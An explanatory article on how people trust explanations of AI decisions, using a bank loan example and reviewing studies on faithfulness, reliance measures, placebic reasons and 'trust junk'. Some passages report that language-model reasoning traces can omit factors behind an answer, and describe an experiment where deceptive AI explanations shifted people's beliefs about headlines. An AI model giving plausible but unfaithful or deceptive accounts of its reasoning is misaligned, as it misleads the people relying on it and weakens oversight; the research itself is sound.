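# Human trust in explanations of AI decisions and the cognitive biases that distort it

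## What it means to trust an AI system's explanation

An explanation of an AI decision is information that accompanies a system's output and offers an account of it. Doctors, judges and loan officers act on such outputs, usually without being able to follow the computation behind them. Researchers call the field that builds and tests these explanations explainable AI. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a literature review for a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, says the field was driven by the worry that decision makers could defend simple statistical models to shareholders and regulators, but not the deep neural networks that replaced them. The review treats persuasion as a proper aim of explanation only when it results from understanding how the system works and what mistakes it can make. However, an explanation can also persuade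 people without giving them that understanding.

Suppose a bank uses a model to predict loan default, and an applicant with an income of £30,000 asks for a loan. The loan officer's screen shows the model's prediction, "likely to default", and lists two reasons: credit score and income. The officer has to decide whether to accept the prediction, and she may also have to explain her decision to the applicant. The review *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) notes that two US laws, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act, require creditors to give reasons for refusing a loan.

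A loan officer might trust an AI system's prediction that an applicant will default. She might trust its explanation that credit score and income drove the prediction. Or she might trust the system to do well across all the applications she handles. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) distinguishes trust in a single prediction from trust in a model, and offers explanations to help with both. Trust in the explanation should be treated separately, because it can be justified when the other two are not. For example, the explanation may accurately report that the model weighed income heavily, while the prediction is bad because the model should not have done so for an applicant who starts a better-paid job next month.

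### The kinds of explanation a reader meets

The list on the officer's screen is a feature attribution: an explanation that lists the inputs that counted most towards a prediction, often with a weight for each. With a simple enough model, anyone can read the weights off directly. Otherwise a separate method has to estimate them. LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, does this by prodding the model. It makes many altered copies of the application, runs each one through the model, gives more weight to the copies that resemble the original, and fits a small, simple model to the results. Formally, the explanation is the simple model *g* that makes this sum as small as possible:

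$$D_x(f, g) + C(g)$$

Here *f* is the bank's model and *x* is the application. *D* measures how badly *g* imitates *f* on the altered copies, giving more weight to copies closer to *x*. *C* grows with the complexity of *g* and is included to keep the explanation readable. A list of two hundred weighted inputs might imitate the model better, but it would be too long for most people to read. The result holds only for applicants similar to this one. Income may top the list for her and hardly matter for someone who earns three times as much.

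A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the inputs that would have led to a different output. In the best-known example, from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because her income was £30,000, and that it would have offered her the loan at £45,000. Ideally, the explanation gives the smallest change that would alter the output, though there may be several, and a change the applicant can make is more useful to her than a smaller one she can't. This kind of explanation describes how the output depends on facts about the applicant without revealing the model's internal workings, and it remains true even if the model is wrong about who defaults.

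Any explanation produced after the output to account for it or justify it is post-hoc, so LIME's lists are post-hoc too. Written post-hoc explanations read like a colleague's note: "Her income leaves little room for repayments, and her credit score points to past trouble with debt." A separate text generator can write that about the bank's model, or a language model can write it about its own verdict. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) call a language model's account of its own output a self-explanation. They argue that the model generates it by the same process as the output, with no access to information about how that process ran.

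A reasoning trace is the text a language model writes before its answer. If the officer gives a model the whole file, it may write several paragraphs that add up the applicant's debts, compare them with her salary and mention a missed payment in March before it gives a verdict. The officer sees either this text or a summary of it, such as "Compared debts with income and found the repayments too high." The summary is a separate text about the trace, and this one leaves out the missed payment. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, treats highlighted inputs, written explanations and step-by-step reasoning as different kinds of explanation, with separate approaches to checking their accuracy.

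### Why the answer is right, and why the model gave it

When a model predicts that a borrower will default, an explanation could be about why she will default, which depends on her finances, or about why the model predicted it, which depends on the software. A two-line explanation on a screen rarely makes clear which of these it is about.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, express the difference in symbols. Let *f*(*X*) be the true outcome for applicant *X* (LIME used *f* for the model) and *g*(*X*) the model's prediction. The model's error *z*(*X*) is 1 where *f*(*X*) and *g*(*X*) differ and 0 where they agree. A person can understand each of the three well or poorly. Loan officers mainly need to understand *f*, because they want to lend to people who will repay. A refused applicant may care more about *g*, and above all about *z*, because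 she wants to know how to appeal.

A faithful explanation correctly reports what produced the output. A plausible explanation convinces the reader, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticised researchers for conflating the two, which they considered dangerous. They describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because legal consequences depend on it. A loan officer at a bank faces a similar problem. If the model relied on the applicant's postcode but the explanation lists credit score and income, the officer passes on a false reason in good faith, and nobody looks into the postcode.

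Readers cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that someone who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation, so a reader's approval measures only plausibility. They also doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful, because an explanation loses information by simplifying. They prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model and type of case.

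A faithful explanation can accompany a wrong answer, as Herrewijnen and colleagues note, in which case it accurately describes bad reasoning. Language models more often raise the opposite worry. According to *State over Tokens* (2025), a trace may set out a valid path to the answer that is not the path the model took. The paper also cites evidence that traces can omit factors that affected the answer. Researchers who study hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up, also use the word "faithfulness", but they mean agreement between the output and the user's input. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) finds that many researchers confuse that sense with the one defined here.

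### Trust and reliance

The standard definition of trust in this area predates the current AI boom and comes from work on autopilots and factory control. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behavior. A loan officer relies on a model when she adopts its output, whatever she thinks of it. Researchers usually measure trust by asking people and reliance by watching them, and the results can differ. Lee and See mention operators who trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. People also rely on systems they don't trust, as when a loan officer with forty files to review accepts the output of a model she considers poor.

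People can trust an AI system too much or too little, and they can also rely on it too much or too little. Lee and See describe the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground after they let a faulty navigation system take it off course for 24 hours, and paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Overreliance means accepting incorrect outputs, and underreliance means rejecting correct ones. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's actual reliability. Matching the system's average reliability is not enough. Suppose the bank's model is right about 95% of salaried applicants and 65% of the self-employed, and the officer trusts it moderately and equally on every file. Over an even mix of files, her trust may match the model's overall accuracy, but it is too low for salaried applicants and too high for the self-employed.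 Lee and See would say that her trust has poor resolution, because it changes little or not at all with large differences in the model's capability.

Defining appropriate reliance by outcome can lead to different judgments of identical decisions. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) illustrates this with two loan applications that have identical inputs, both of which the model labels "unlikely to default". The loan officer accepts both, and one borrower repays while the other defaults. By outcome, her reliance was appropriate in the first case and excessive in the second, although nothing could have told the cases apart. Fok prefers to call reliance appropriate whenever the AI is expected to do better than the human. The objection is sound, because some good risks default and even an officer who follows the best available policy will sometimes be counted as overrelying. Most researchers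 still judge reliance by outcome, so some of the overreliance they count is due to chance.

Jacovi and Miller (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, agree with Lee and See that trust requires risk. The loan officer's risk is that the applicant defaults. Jacovi and Miller then distinguish trust, which is the user's attitude, from trustworthiness, which is the model's capacity to do what the user relies on it to do. What the user relies on has to be explicit, because a model can be trustworthy for predicting default but not for treating applicants fairly. Trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness caused it, which can be tested by making the model worse and seeing whether trust falls. If the officer's confidence comes from the tidy bar chart beside each prediction, the bank could put a bad model behind the same chart and her confidence would not change. Her trust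 would be unwarranted even if the original model was good and she came to no harm.

Jacovi and Miller describe two sources of warranted trust. Extrinsic trust comes from the model's behaviour, such as a long record of correct predictions. Intrinsic trust comes from its reasoning, when the user understands how the model reached its output and the process matches her own idea of how it should be reached. Explanations mostly support intrinsic trust, but if an explanation is unfaithful to the model's reasoning, the user can feel this match without having understood anything about the model.

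### The hope that explanations would expose errors

Researchers in this literature wanted explanations to help people judge whether a model deserves trust, not merely to raise trust. Jacovi and Miller count distrust of an untrustworthy model among the proper goals of explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues reasoned that people know things about the subject, so once they see the reasons for a prediction, they can accept the sound ones and reject the rest. Their example is a classifier that sorts online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It scored 94% on held-out data, but LIME listed words like "Posting" and "Host" as reasons for its predictions. These words come from the message headers and have nothing to do with religion, so a reader can see that something is wrong without technical training.

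The example works because the bad reasons look bad. Explanations can help readers judge when to trust an AI system only if readers can tell explanations of wrong outputs from explanations of right ones. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) describes signals of unreliability in an explanation and notes that some readers may miss them.

Chen and colleagues give a theoretical reason why the reader has to supply part of this. Existing methods mostly derive the explanation from the model, so it carries information about *g* but none about *f*. The officer must already know something about how income relates to default to get from "the model relied on income" to "the model is wrong about her". They argue that, without assumptions about such knowledge, explanations can improve a person's understanding of the model's behaviour but not of the right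 answer or the model's errors.

Loan files meet the condition badly, and Fok describes two ways in which they fail. The output can be wrong even though the reason is credible. Low income and a poor credit score are sensible grounds for predicting default, and they look just as sensible when the applicant would have repaid. The output can also be right even though the reason is bad, in which case an officer who rejects it because the list mentions the postcode rejects a correct prediction. Fok contrasts this with an AI system that reports that a maze has a way out and draws the path, which anyone can check by tracing it. Nothing on a loan officer's screen allows a similar check, because default lies in the future and depends partly on luck.

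A faithful explanation can fail to help users catch a model's errors, and an unfaithful one can succeed. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights misrepresent how the model works, but users would still do better with them because they would learn that highlighted punctuation signals an error. The loan officer deciding whether to lend and the applicant who wants to know why the bank refused her need different things from the same explanation.

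### Four kinds of consistency

Readers have no direct way to check an explanation, so they judge it by whether it is consistent. "Consistent" can mean four distinct things.

An explanation can be internally consistent, unlike a written justification that calls the applicant's income sufficient and later gives insufficient income as the reason for refusal.

An explanation can agree with explanations of the same or similar cases. For example, a loan officer might run a file again and get the same two reasons, credit score and income, or find that an applicant with almost the same figures got those reasons too. Jacovi and Goldberg note that researchers commonly assume a faithful method should give similar explanations when inputs and outputs are similar.

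An AI system's explanation can agree with the ones it gave earlier. An explanation shift is a change over time in the reasons a system gives for the same or similar cases. For example, a bank's system might list credit score and income for an applicant in March, then list income and length of employment for the same file in June, after the bank has retrained the model. One simple measure of this shift is feature agreement, the share of top-ranked features that two explanations have in common. Here it is 0.5, because the explanations share one of their two features.

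Finally, an explanation can agree with what the reader already believes. Suppose two loan officers see the same explanation from the same model, and it lists "income" as a factor. The officer who has always thought that low earners default will find that entry satisfying, while a colleague who attributes default to divorce and illness will not.

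## Measuring whether the trust is deserved

If the same explanation satisfies one loan officer and irritates another, the bank has learned something about the officers but very little about its model. To find out whether the officers trust the model when they should, the bank has to compare their decisions with outcomes it already knows.

### Running the test

Old loans suit this test because the bank knows which borrowers repaid. The test leaves out refused applicants, since the bank does not know whether they would have repaid. The bank runs its model on the old files and picks some that the model gets right and a fair number that it gets wrong. If the model is right about 95% of applicants, 100 randomly chosen files would contain only about five errors, too few to show whether the officer can catch them.

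The officer reads each file and records a decision, then sees the model's prediction with its explanation and decides again. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, argue that the first decision is essential. Without it, nobody can tell whether she recognised correct advice as correct or would have made the same decision anyway. A second group of officers should review the same files without explanations so that the bank can tell what the explanations contributed.

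Finally, the bank should score the files the model got right separately from the files it got wrong. If most of the advice in a test is right, anything that makes people follow more of it will raise the overall score, even if they get no better at spotting wrong advice. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The explanations' effect on following advice did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice, and the paper warns against taking the gain as evidence that people could tell the two apart.

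### What each measure misses

The easiest way to measure trust is to ask people how much they trust the system. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) compared such answers with the behaviour of 300 people who used AI advice to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Reported trust correlated only weakly with how often participants agreed with the AI (*r* = 0.25), explaining about 6% of the variation in agreement. Researchers usually want a correlation above 0.5, or even 0.7, before they accept that two scales measure the same thing. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found a stronger correlation of 0.425, but that still leaves more than 80% of the variation unexplained. Even a perfect correlation would show only that people act on the trust they report, not that the advice was good.

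Behavioural measures also have gaps, which are easiest to see in a numerical example. Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 files, and her first decisions and the model's are each right on 70. She and the model disagree on 40 files, and each is right on 20 of them. After seeing the model's output, she switches to its answer on 12 of the 20 where it is right and on 8 of the 20 where it is wrong. She keeps her first decision on all the other files.

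| Measure | What it counts | Her score | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final decisions that match the model's | 80% | Whether the model was right, and whether she would have agreed anyway |
| Switch rate | Disagreements in which she adopts the model's answer | 50% | Whether the model was right |
| Final accuracy | Final decisions that are correct | 74% | Whether she or the model deserves the credit |
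| Overreliance | Incorrect outputs she ends up agreeing with | 60% | Which of these mistakes she had already made herself |
| Underreliance | Correct outputs she ends up rejecting | 11% | How many correct outputs merely matched her first decision |
| Relative AI reliance | Disagreements with a correct model in which she switches | 60% | Every file on which they agreed from the start |
| Relative self-reliance | Disagreements with an incorrect model in which she holds firm | 60% | Every file on which they agreed from the start |

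Her overreliance score is high because she ended up agreeing with 18 of the model's 30 errors, but on 10 of those she had made the same mistake before she saw the output. She switched to the model's wrong answer on only eight. Schemmer and colleagues designed the last two measures in the table to separate these cases. The measures leave out files on which the person and the model agreed at the start, because nobody can observe whether the person relied on the model or on herself. That is reasonable, but the model may have done harm on those files too, because an officer who doubts her answer has less reason to check it again when the model's output matches her mistake.

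Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance need to be interpreted together. An officer who switches on 16 of 20 files in each group scores 80% on the first and 20% on the second, but she still ends with the 70 correct decisions she started with. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports a similar pattern. Relative AI reliance was higher when explanations included examples than when they only listed features, while relative self-reliance was lower with examples than with no explanation. A simple reading of both results is that examples made people more willing to switch, whether or not they should have. A researcher who published only the first result could call examples a success.

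When the officer gives a probability instead of a yes or no, researchers can measure her weight on advice, the share of the distance to the model's figure that she moves:

$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{AI estimate} - \text{first estimate}}$$

If a loan officer first puts the risk of default at 30%, sees the model's estimate of 70% and settles on 50%, the weight she gives the model is 0.5. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) chose this measure of influence because it does not depend on whether the AI was right. For the same reason, it cannot show whether the influence did any good. The fraction also becomes unstable when the two starting estimates are close, so they dropped cases in which the estimates differed by less than 15 percentage points. Averages can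 also mislead, because an officer who moves well past the model's figure on one file (1.5) and away from it on the next (−0.5) has the same average as one who moves halfway towards it both times.

Researchers do not agree on which measures of appropriate reliance to report. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured it in some form. Researchers reported final accuracy in 16 of them, overreliance in 13, relative AI reliance in 10 and underreliance in only 8. Two research teams can therefore both claim that explanations improved reliance without reporting any of the same measures.

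### A worked example with exam problems

A user study from May 2026 provides enough data to do the arithmetic for real people. The researchers recruited about 25 people for each of five conditions through Prolific, an online platform for finding study participants. Each person saw eight physics, chemistry and mathematics problems of the kind set in Indian engineering entrance exams, along with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

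One group saw only the model's answer. The others also saw its reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a one-sided explanation or a two-sided explanation. For the one-sided version, the researchers told a model to explain why the answer was correct, even when it wasn't. The two-sided version gave reasons the answer might be correct and reasons it might be incorrect. Participants recorded their own initial answer only if they said they knew it immediately, so most have no initial answer to compare with their final one, and relative AI reliance can't be calculated.

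The researchers' main measure was false trust:

$$\text{false trust} = \frac{\text{incorrect answers accepted}}{\text{all answers accepted}}$$

Someone who accepted every answer would score 50% here, because half the answers were wrong. The table gives the study's results, except for the last two columns, which follow from the first two as explained below.

| Condition | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers accepted | False trust | Accuracy | *d′* | Criterion *c* |
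|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.1% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 | −0.19 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 57.5% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.5% | 0.57 | −0.39 |

The researchers concluded that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", because they make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are correct. They said the two-sided explanation was the only condition that really helped people tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

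That claim combines two things that signal detection theory separates. Psychologists use the theory for tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise, where a listener can score many hits simply by saying "yes" a lot. Here a hit is accepting a correct answer, and a false alarm is accepting an incorrect one. If *H* is the hit rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, then discrimination, written *d′*, and the response criterion *c* are:

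$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

The function *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. A *d′* of zero means the person accepts correct and incorrect answers at the same rate. A person with a *d′* of 1 and no leaning toward "correct" or "incorrect" would be right about 69% of the time when half the answers are wrong. The criterion *c* measures this leaning, and a negative value means the person tends to say "correct". For reasoning traces, *z*(0.75) is 0.67 and *z*(0.54) is 0.10, so *d′* is 0.57 and *c* is −0.39.

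Many papers give only accuracy and recall, which is another name for the hit rate. When half the outputs are wrong, the false-alarm rate follows from those two:

$$F = 1 + H - 2 \times \text{accuracy}$$

This also helps check a paper's figures. The main text of the exam study contains an unimportant error. It gives an accuracy of 53.8% for the answer alone, which implies a false-alarm rate of 52.8% and a *d′* of 0.19. The appendix gives 53.1%, which matches the 54.2% of incorrect answers accepted and implies a *d′* of 0.16.

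By this measure, people who saw reasoning traces told correct answers from incorrect ones about as well as people who saw two-sided explanations (0.57 against 0.54). The two groups differed mostly in their criterion, with trace readers more inclined to accept whatever they saw. The group that saw no explanation had the worst discrimination and the highest false trust. Compared with the answer alone, traces raised acceptance of correct answers by almost 15 percentage points and left acceptance of incorrect ones unchanged, which doesn't fit the headline that they raise acceptance "regardless" of correctness. One-sided explanations fit it a little better because they raised acceptance of incorrect answers by about four points, but they raised acceptance of correct answers by more than three times as much.

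The study is too small to prove that reasoning traces are informative. If every response counts as independent, the gap in *d′* between traces and the answer alone is 0.42, with a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 0.9. But responses from the same person are not independent, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

The researchers' own significance tests are no firmer. They compared each of the other four conditions with the two-sided explanation, so they never tested traces against the answer alone, a comparison their main claim depends on. Two-sided explanations beat the answer alone on accuracy (*p* = 0.032), but the researchers' interval for the same gain in raw percentages ran from −2.6 to +17.0 points. On acceptance of incorrect answers, two-sided explanations differed significantly from one-sided ones (*p* = 0.017), but not from traces (*p* = 0.139) or the answer alone (*p* = 0.156).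 A standard correction for four comparisons per outcome would require a *p*-value below 0.0125, which neither significant result meets. The study suggests that one-sided arguments are riskier than two-sided ones, but it does not establish that two-sided explanations are the only kind that helps.

Participants' ratings are another reason not to rely on self-report. People said the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer for 83.0% of one-sided explanations and 56.5% of reasoning traces. But the one-sided explanations came from a separate request to defend the answer, so they could not show how the model had reached it. People also accepted more incorrect answers with one-sided explanations than in any other condition.

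Even a reader who judges well can have a low *d′*. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) note that people in experiments often fail to distinguish correct AI advice from wrong advice, and that explanations have rarely helped. Schemmer and colleagues separate systematic errors, which people may learn to recognise, from random ones, which have no pattern. If all the model's errors were random, like the default in Fok's pair of identical applications, an officer who followed the best available policy would still have a *d′* near zero.

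### Design choices that change the result

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice allows better measurement, but it can also change what they do with the advice. Spillner and colleagues had half their participants decide first and showed the other half the AI's suggestion immediately. Deciding first raised the odds of accepting incorrect advice by nearly 60%, although earlier work had suggested it would make people think harder and overrely less.

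The effect of explanations on reported trust also depended on the procedure, so an experiment that used only one procedure would have led to a different conclusion about explanations. Participants who saw explanations reported more trust in the two-step version than in the one-step version (3.34 against 3.09 on a five-point scale), while those who saw none reported slightly less.

The overreliance result warrants caution because the AI was simulated and participants had nothing at stake. Only four of the AI's 15 predictions were wrong, and everyone saw the same four, so a few persuasive errors may have strongly influenced the result. Still, a bank whose officers will see the prediction as soon as they open a file should not assume that a two-step test shows how much they will overrely on it at work. It could run both versions, using the two-step group to learn when officers change their minds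 and the one-step group to estimate how often they will accept errors in practice.

Whether participants can check the answer themselves matters at least as much. In the exam study, when people said they knew the solution immediately, those who saw only the model's answer judged it correctly 80.0% of the time, against 63.6% for those who also saw the trace. On problems they said they could not solve, the order reversed, with 46.7% for the answer alone and 58.9% with the trace. The groups were small and self-selected, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But the reversal is plausible, because someone who can solve the problem needs no help, and reading several paragraphs of fluent working may make her doubt a sound judgement. A loan officer can't look up whether an applicant will default, so results from people who could check the answer are a poor guide to how well she will judge a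 model's prediction.

The choice of participants raises a similar problem. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers. A crowd worker who has never assessed a loan lacks the knowledge to recognize a bad reason for a loan decision.

Outcome feedback, telling people after each case what actually happened, can affect their reliance on a model much more than an explanation does. Ahn and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,511 participants in total, who predicted whether couples from a speed-dating event would want a second date. Participants predicted first without help and then with a model that was right about 79% of the time. Some also saw bar charts of the features that most influenced the model's predictions, either overall or for that couple, and some learned the outcome after each prediction. Feedback raised the average weight on advice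 by roughly 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The charts had smaller effects that were not reliable.

The extra trust did little to improve accuracy. Prediction errors fell slightly with feedback in the first experiment and not detectably in the second. Ahn and colleagues found that feedback made extreme responses more common in both directions. The share of predictions that went beyond the AI's figure rose from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3% to nearly 7%. Participants who followed the AI and saw it do worse than their own first guess tended to go against it on later cases. A test with feedback therefore partly measures how people react to the AI's latest poor prediction. Loan officers usually wait months or years to learn whether a borrower repaid, so a test without feedback is closer to their work.

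The last choice is how often the AI should be right, which affects some measures even if people behave the same way. Suppose the exam study had used a model that was right 90% of the time, and trace readers had still accepted 75% of its correct answers and 54% of its incorrect ones. Their false trust would have dropped from 42% to about 7%, because there would have been fewer wrong answers to accept. Discrimination and criterion would have stayed the same, so they are better for comparing experiments whose models differ in accuracy.

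The ranking of explanations can change too. With the 90% model and the same acceptance rates, trace readers would judge 72% of the answers correctly and readers of two-sided explanations 66%, because trace readers accept more answers and most answers are right. Someone who accepted everything without reading it would score 90%. In practice, acceptance rates would probably rise as people noticed how often the model was right. For the same reason, a bank's officers may be warier in a test full of errors than they are at work. The bank can use such a test to measure how well they tell the model's good predictions from its bad ones, but to learn how readily they accept predictions at work, it also needs a sample in which errors are as rare as in real files.

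## Finding which features of an explanation win trust

Suppose the bank runs its test and finds that officers who see explanations accept more of the model's predictions, both right and wrong. The test wouldn't show which features of the explanations caused this. An explanation gives a reason and adds detail, but it may also sound expert, and it may be good enough to make the model look good too. To find out which of these matters, the bank has to change one and keep the others the same. Few published experiments do this completely.

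### Reasons that carry no information

People may respond simply to being given a reason. *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) tested this at a university copying machine. An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to make copies and asked to go first. Some heard only the request, some also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush", and the rest heard "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone who wants to use a copying machine. Langer and colleagues called the last kind of reason placebic, because it has the form of a reason but adds no information.

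An empty reason should work no better than no reason if people weigh what they hear, but as well as a real one if they habitually agree to any request that comes with a reason. The researchers counted the favour as small when the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large when the experimenter had more.

| Request | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
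| No reason | 60% of 15 people | 24% of 25 |
| Empty reason | 93% of 15 | 24% of 25 |
| Real reason | 94% of 16 | 42% of 24 |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for small favours but had no effect for large ones. Langer and colleagues concluded that people act out of habit when agreeing is a small inconvenience and consider the reason when it is a larger one.

The statistician Andrew Gelman complains in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) that popular accounts usually leave out the large favours. He also shows that the small-favour result rests on little data, with 14 people out of 15 agreeing instead of 9 out of 15. The difference is 33 percentage points with a standard error of 14, so the true effect could be from about 5 to about 60 points. Gelman quotes the abstract of a partial replication by Folkes (1985), who did not get the same result.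 In one of her studies, people agreed less often when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently listening. But Folkes used different wording from the original, and neither set of studies settles the matter.

It is also unclear whether accepting a model's prediction is a small favour or a large one. A bad loan can cost the bank a lot of money, but agreeing with the model takes the loan officer almost no effort, while overruling it may mean writing a justification. If people examine a reason because agreeing would take effort, high stakes for the bank may not be enough to make her examine the model's explanation.

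Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same design on a mock-up of an app that recommends meals. Thirty people with a background in IT, split into three groups of ten, used it to plan a diet for an imaginary mother. One group saw no explanations, and another saw empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The third saw real explanations, which described what the algorithm calculated and how certain it was. Nine of the ten people who saw empty explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with all ten who saw real ones and only two of the ten who saw none.

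The app recommended a salad for lunch. Four people in each group with explanations chose it, and nobody in the group without them did. The groups are too small for this to mean much. Even if empty explanations had no effect, all four people who chose salad in the empty-explanation and no-explanation groups would fall in the same group about 9% of the time. The empty explanation also included some information that people without explanations did not see, a claim that the recommended meal would give the best result. The four who chose the salad after reading this claim said they wanted the best result for the mother.

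Eiband and colleagues' most useful contribution is their advice to include a group that receives empty explanations in future experiments. Comparing this group with one that receives no explanation measures the effect of having any explanation at all, and comparing it with one that receives real explanations measures the effect of their content. The bank could give a third of its officers the sentence "The model based this prediction on the information in the application." If these officers accept as many predictions as those who see the actual reasons, the reasons are not what leads officers to accept predictions.

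*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) followed this design with 189 people, who learned to choose the best age for claiming a US state pension. After each of ten practice cases, everyone saw the right answer. One group also read useful explanations, for example that a person who will live long should claim later to get higher monthly payments. Another group read empty ones, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual." In a test without help, people who had read useful explanations missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 for empty explanations and 2.87 for none. Yet the two groups that read explanations were equally satisfied with the AI agent.

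People who read empty explanations were no more satisfied with their practice than people who read none. This is only weak evidence against the idea that the mere presence of an explanation wins trust, because the researchers measured satisfaction instead of trust, and the statements people rated were about how well the practice had prepared them. Shymanski and colleagues describe two other experiments, whose results conflict. In Liu (2021), empty explanations raised trust when people thought a human had given them, but not when they thought a machine had. In Pias and colleagues (2024), empty explanations made people agree with an AI classifier much more often.

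### Whether the reason has to make sense

If the word "because" were enough to win trust, a reason would work equally well whether or not it supported its conclusion. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that bears on this. In it, 589 people rated how true news headlines were on a five-point scale, received feedback from an AI system, and could then revise their ratings. Some people saw only a label, "This is true" or "This is false", while others also read a reason written by GPT-3, an early large language model. The researchers made some of the feedback deceptive, calling a false headline true or a true one false.

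A deceptive label with no explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Adding a deceptive explanation moved beliefs another 0.32 and 0.72 points in the wrong direction, so more than two thirds of the total effect came from the label alone. Researchers who compared deceptive explanations only with no feedback would attribute both effects to the explanation.

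The researchers also sorted the explanations by whether their logic was valid. In a valid explanation, the reason would establish the label if it were true, whereas in an invalid one it only seemed to. Deceptive explanations of false headlines were 0.35 points less convincing when they were invalid, a difference about as large as the gain from adding a reason. Both kinds used the word "because", so that word can't account for the difference. For true headlines, the researchers found no reliable difference between valid and invalid reasons. They selected explanations that GPT-3 had already written instead of writing matched pairs, so the valid and invalid explanations may have differed in more than logic.

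Danry and colleagues make a stronger claim in their title, that deceptive explanations change people's beliefs more often than honest ones. They did not preregister this comparison, meaning they did not commit to it before collecting the data. The difference may arise because someone who already leans towards the truth can shift only a little further when an honest explanation confirms her view, but much further when a deceptive one contradicts it. A fairer comparison would use headlines that people start out undecided about.

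### Length and detail

Extra detail may raise trust because it looks like evidence of careful work, or because readers who can't follow all of it give up and defer. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) tested this in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, using a model that nobody should have trusted. It predicted that Black men would fail the US bar exam and that everyone else would pass. They borrow the term "trust junk" from earlier work for material that makes a model seem trustworthy without revealing anything useful about it.

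Each of the 83 participants judged whether eight candidates would pass. They all saw each candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the system. One group saw nothing else, a second also saw statistics about the model's accuracy, and a third saw those statistics plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of similar candidates. All the information was correct, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and gender.

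The group that saw everything agreed with the model on 82.6% of candidates, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups. Its average trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 for the group that saw least. Its overreliance, as the researchers measured it, was also higher, at 89.3% compared with 75.3%. In the group that saw least, 12 of 28 people mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, and fewer people did in the groups that saw more. Ratings of the model's overall bias and ethics did not differ reliably between groups. Nobody worked out exactly how the model made its predictions.

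The accuracy statistic is true but misleading. The model was right about 93.7% of candidates, but predicting a pass for everybody would have been right about 94.8%. Similarly, if 95% of a bank's borrowers repay, the bank could truthfully call its model 94% accurate even though a rule that predicts repayment for everyone would make fewer mistakes. A loan officer needs to know how accurate that rule is to interpret the model's accuracy.

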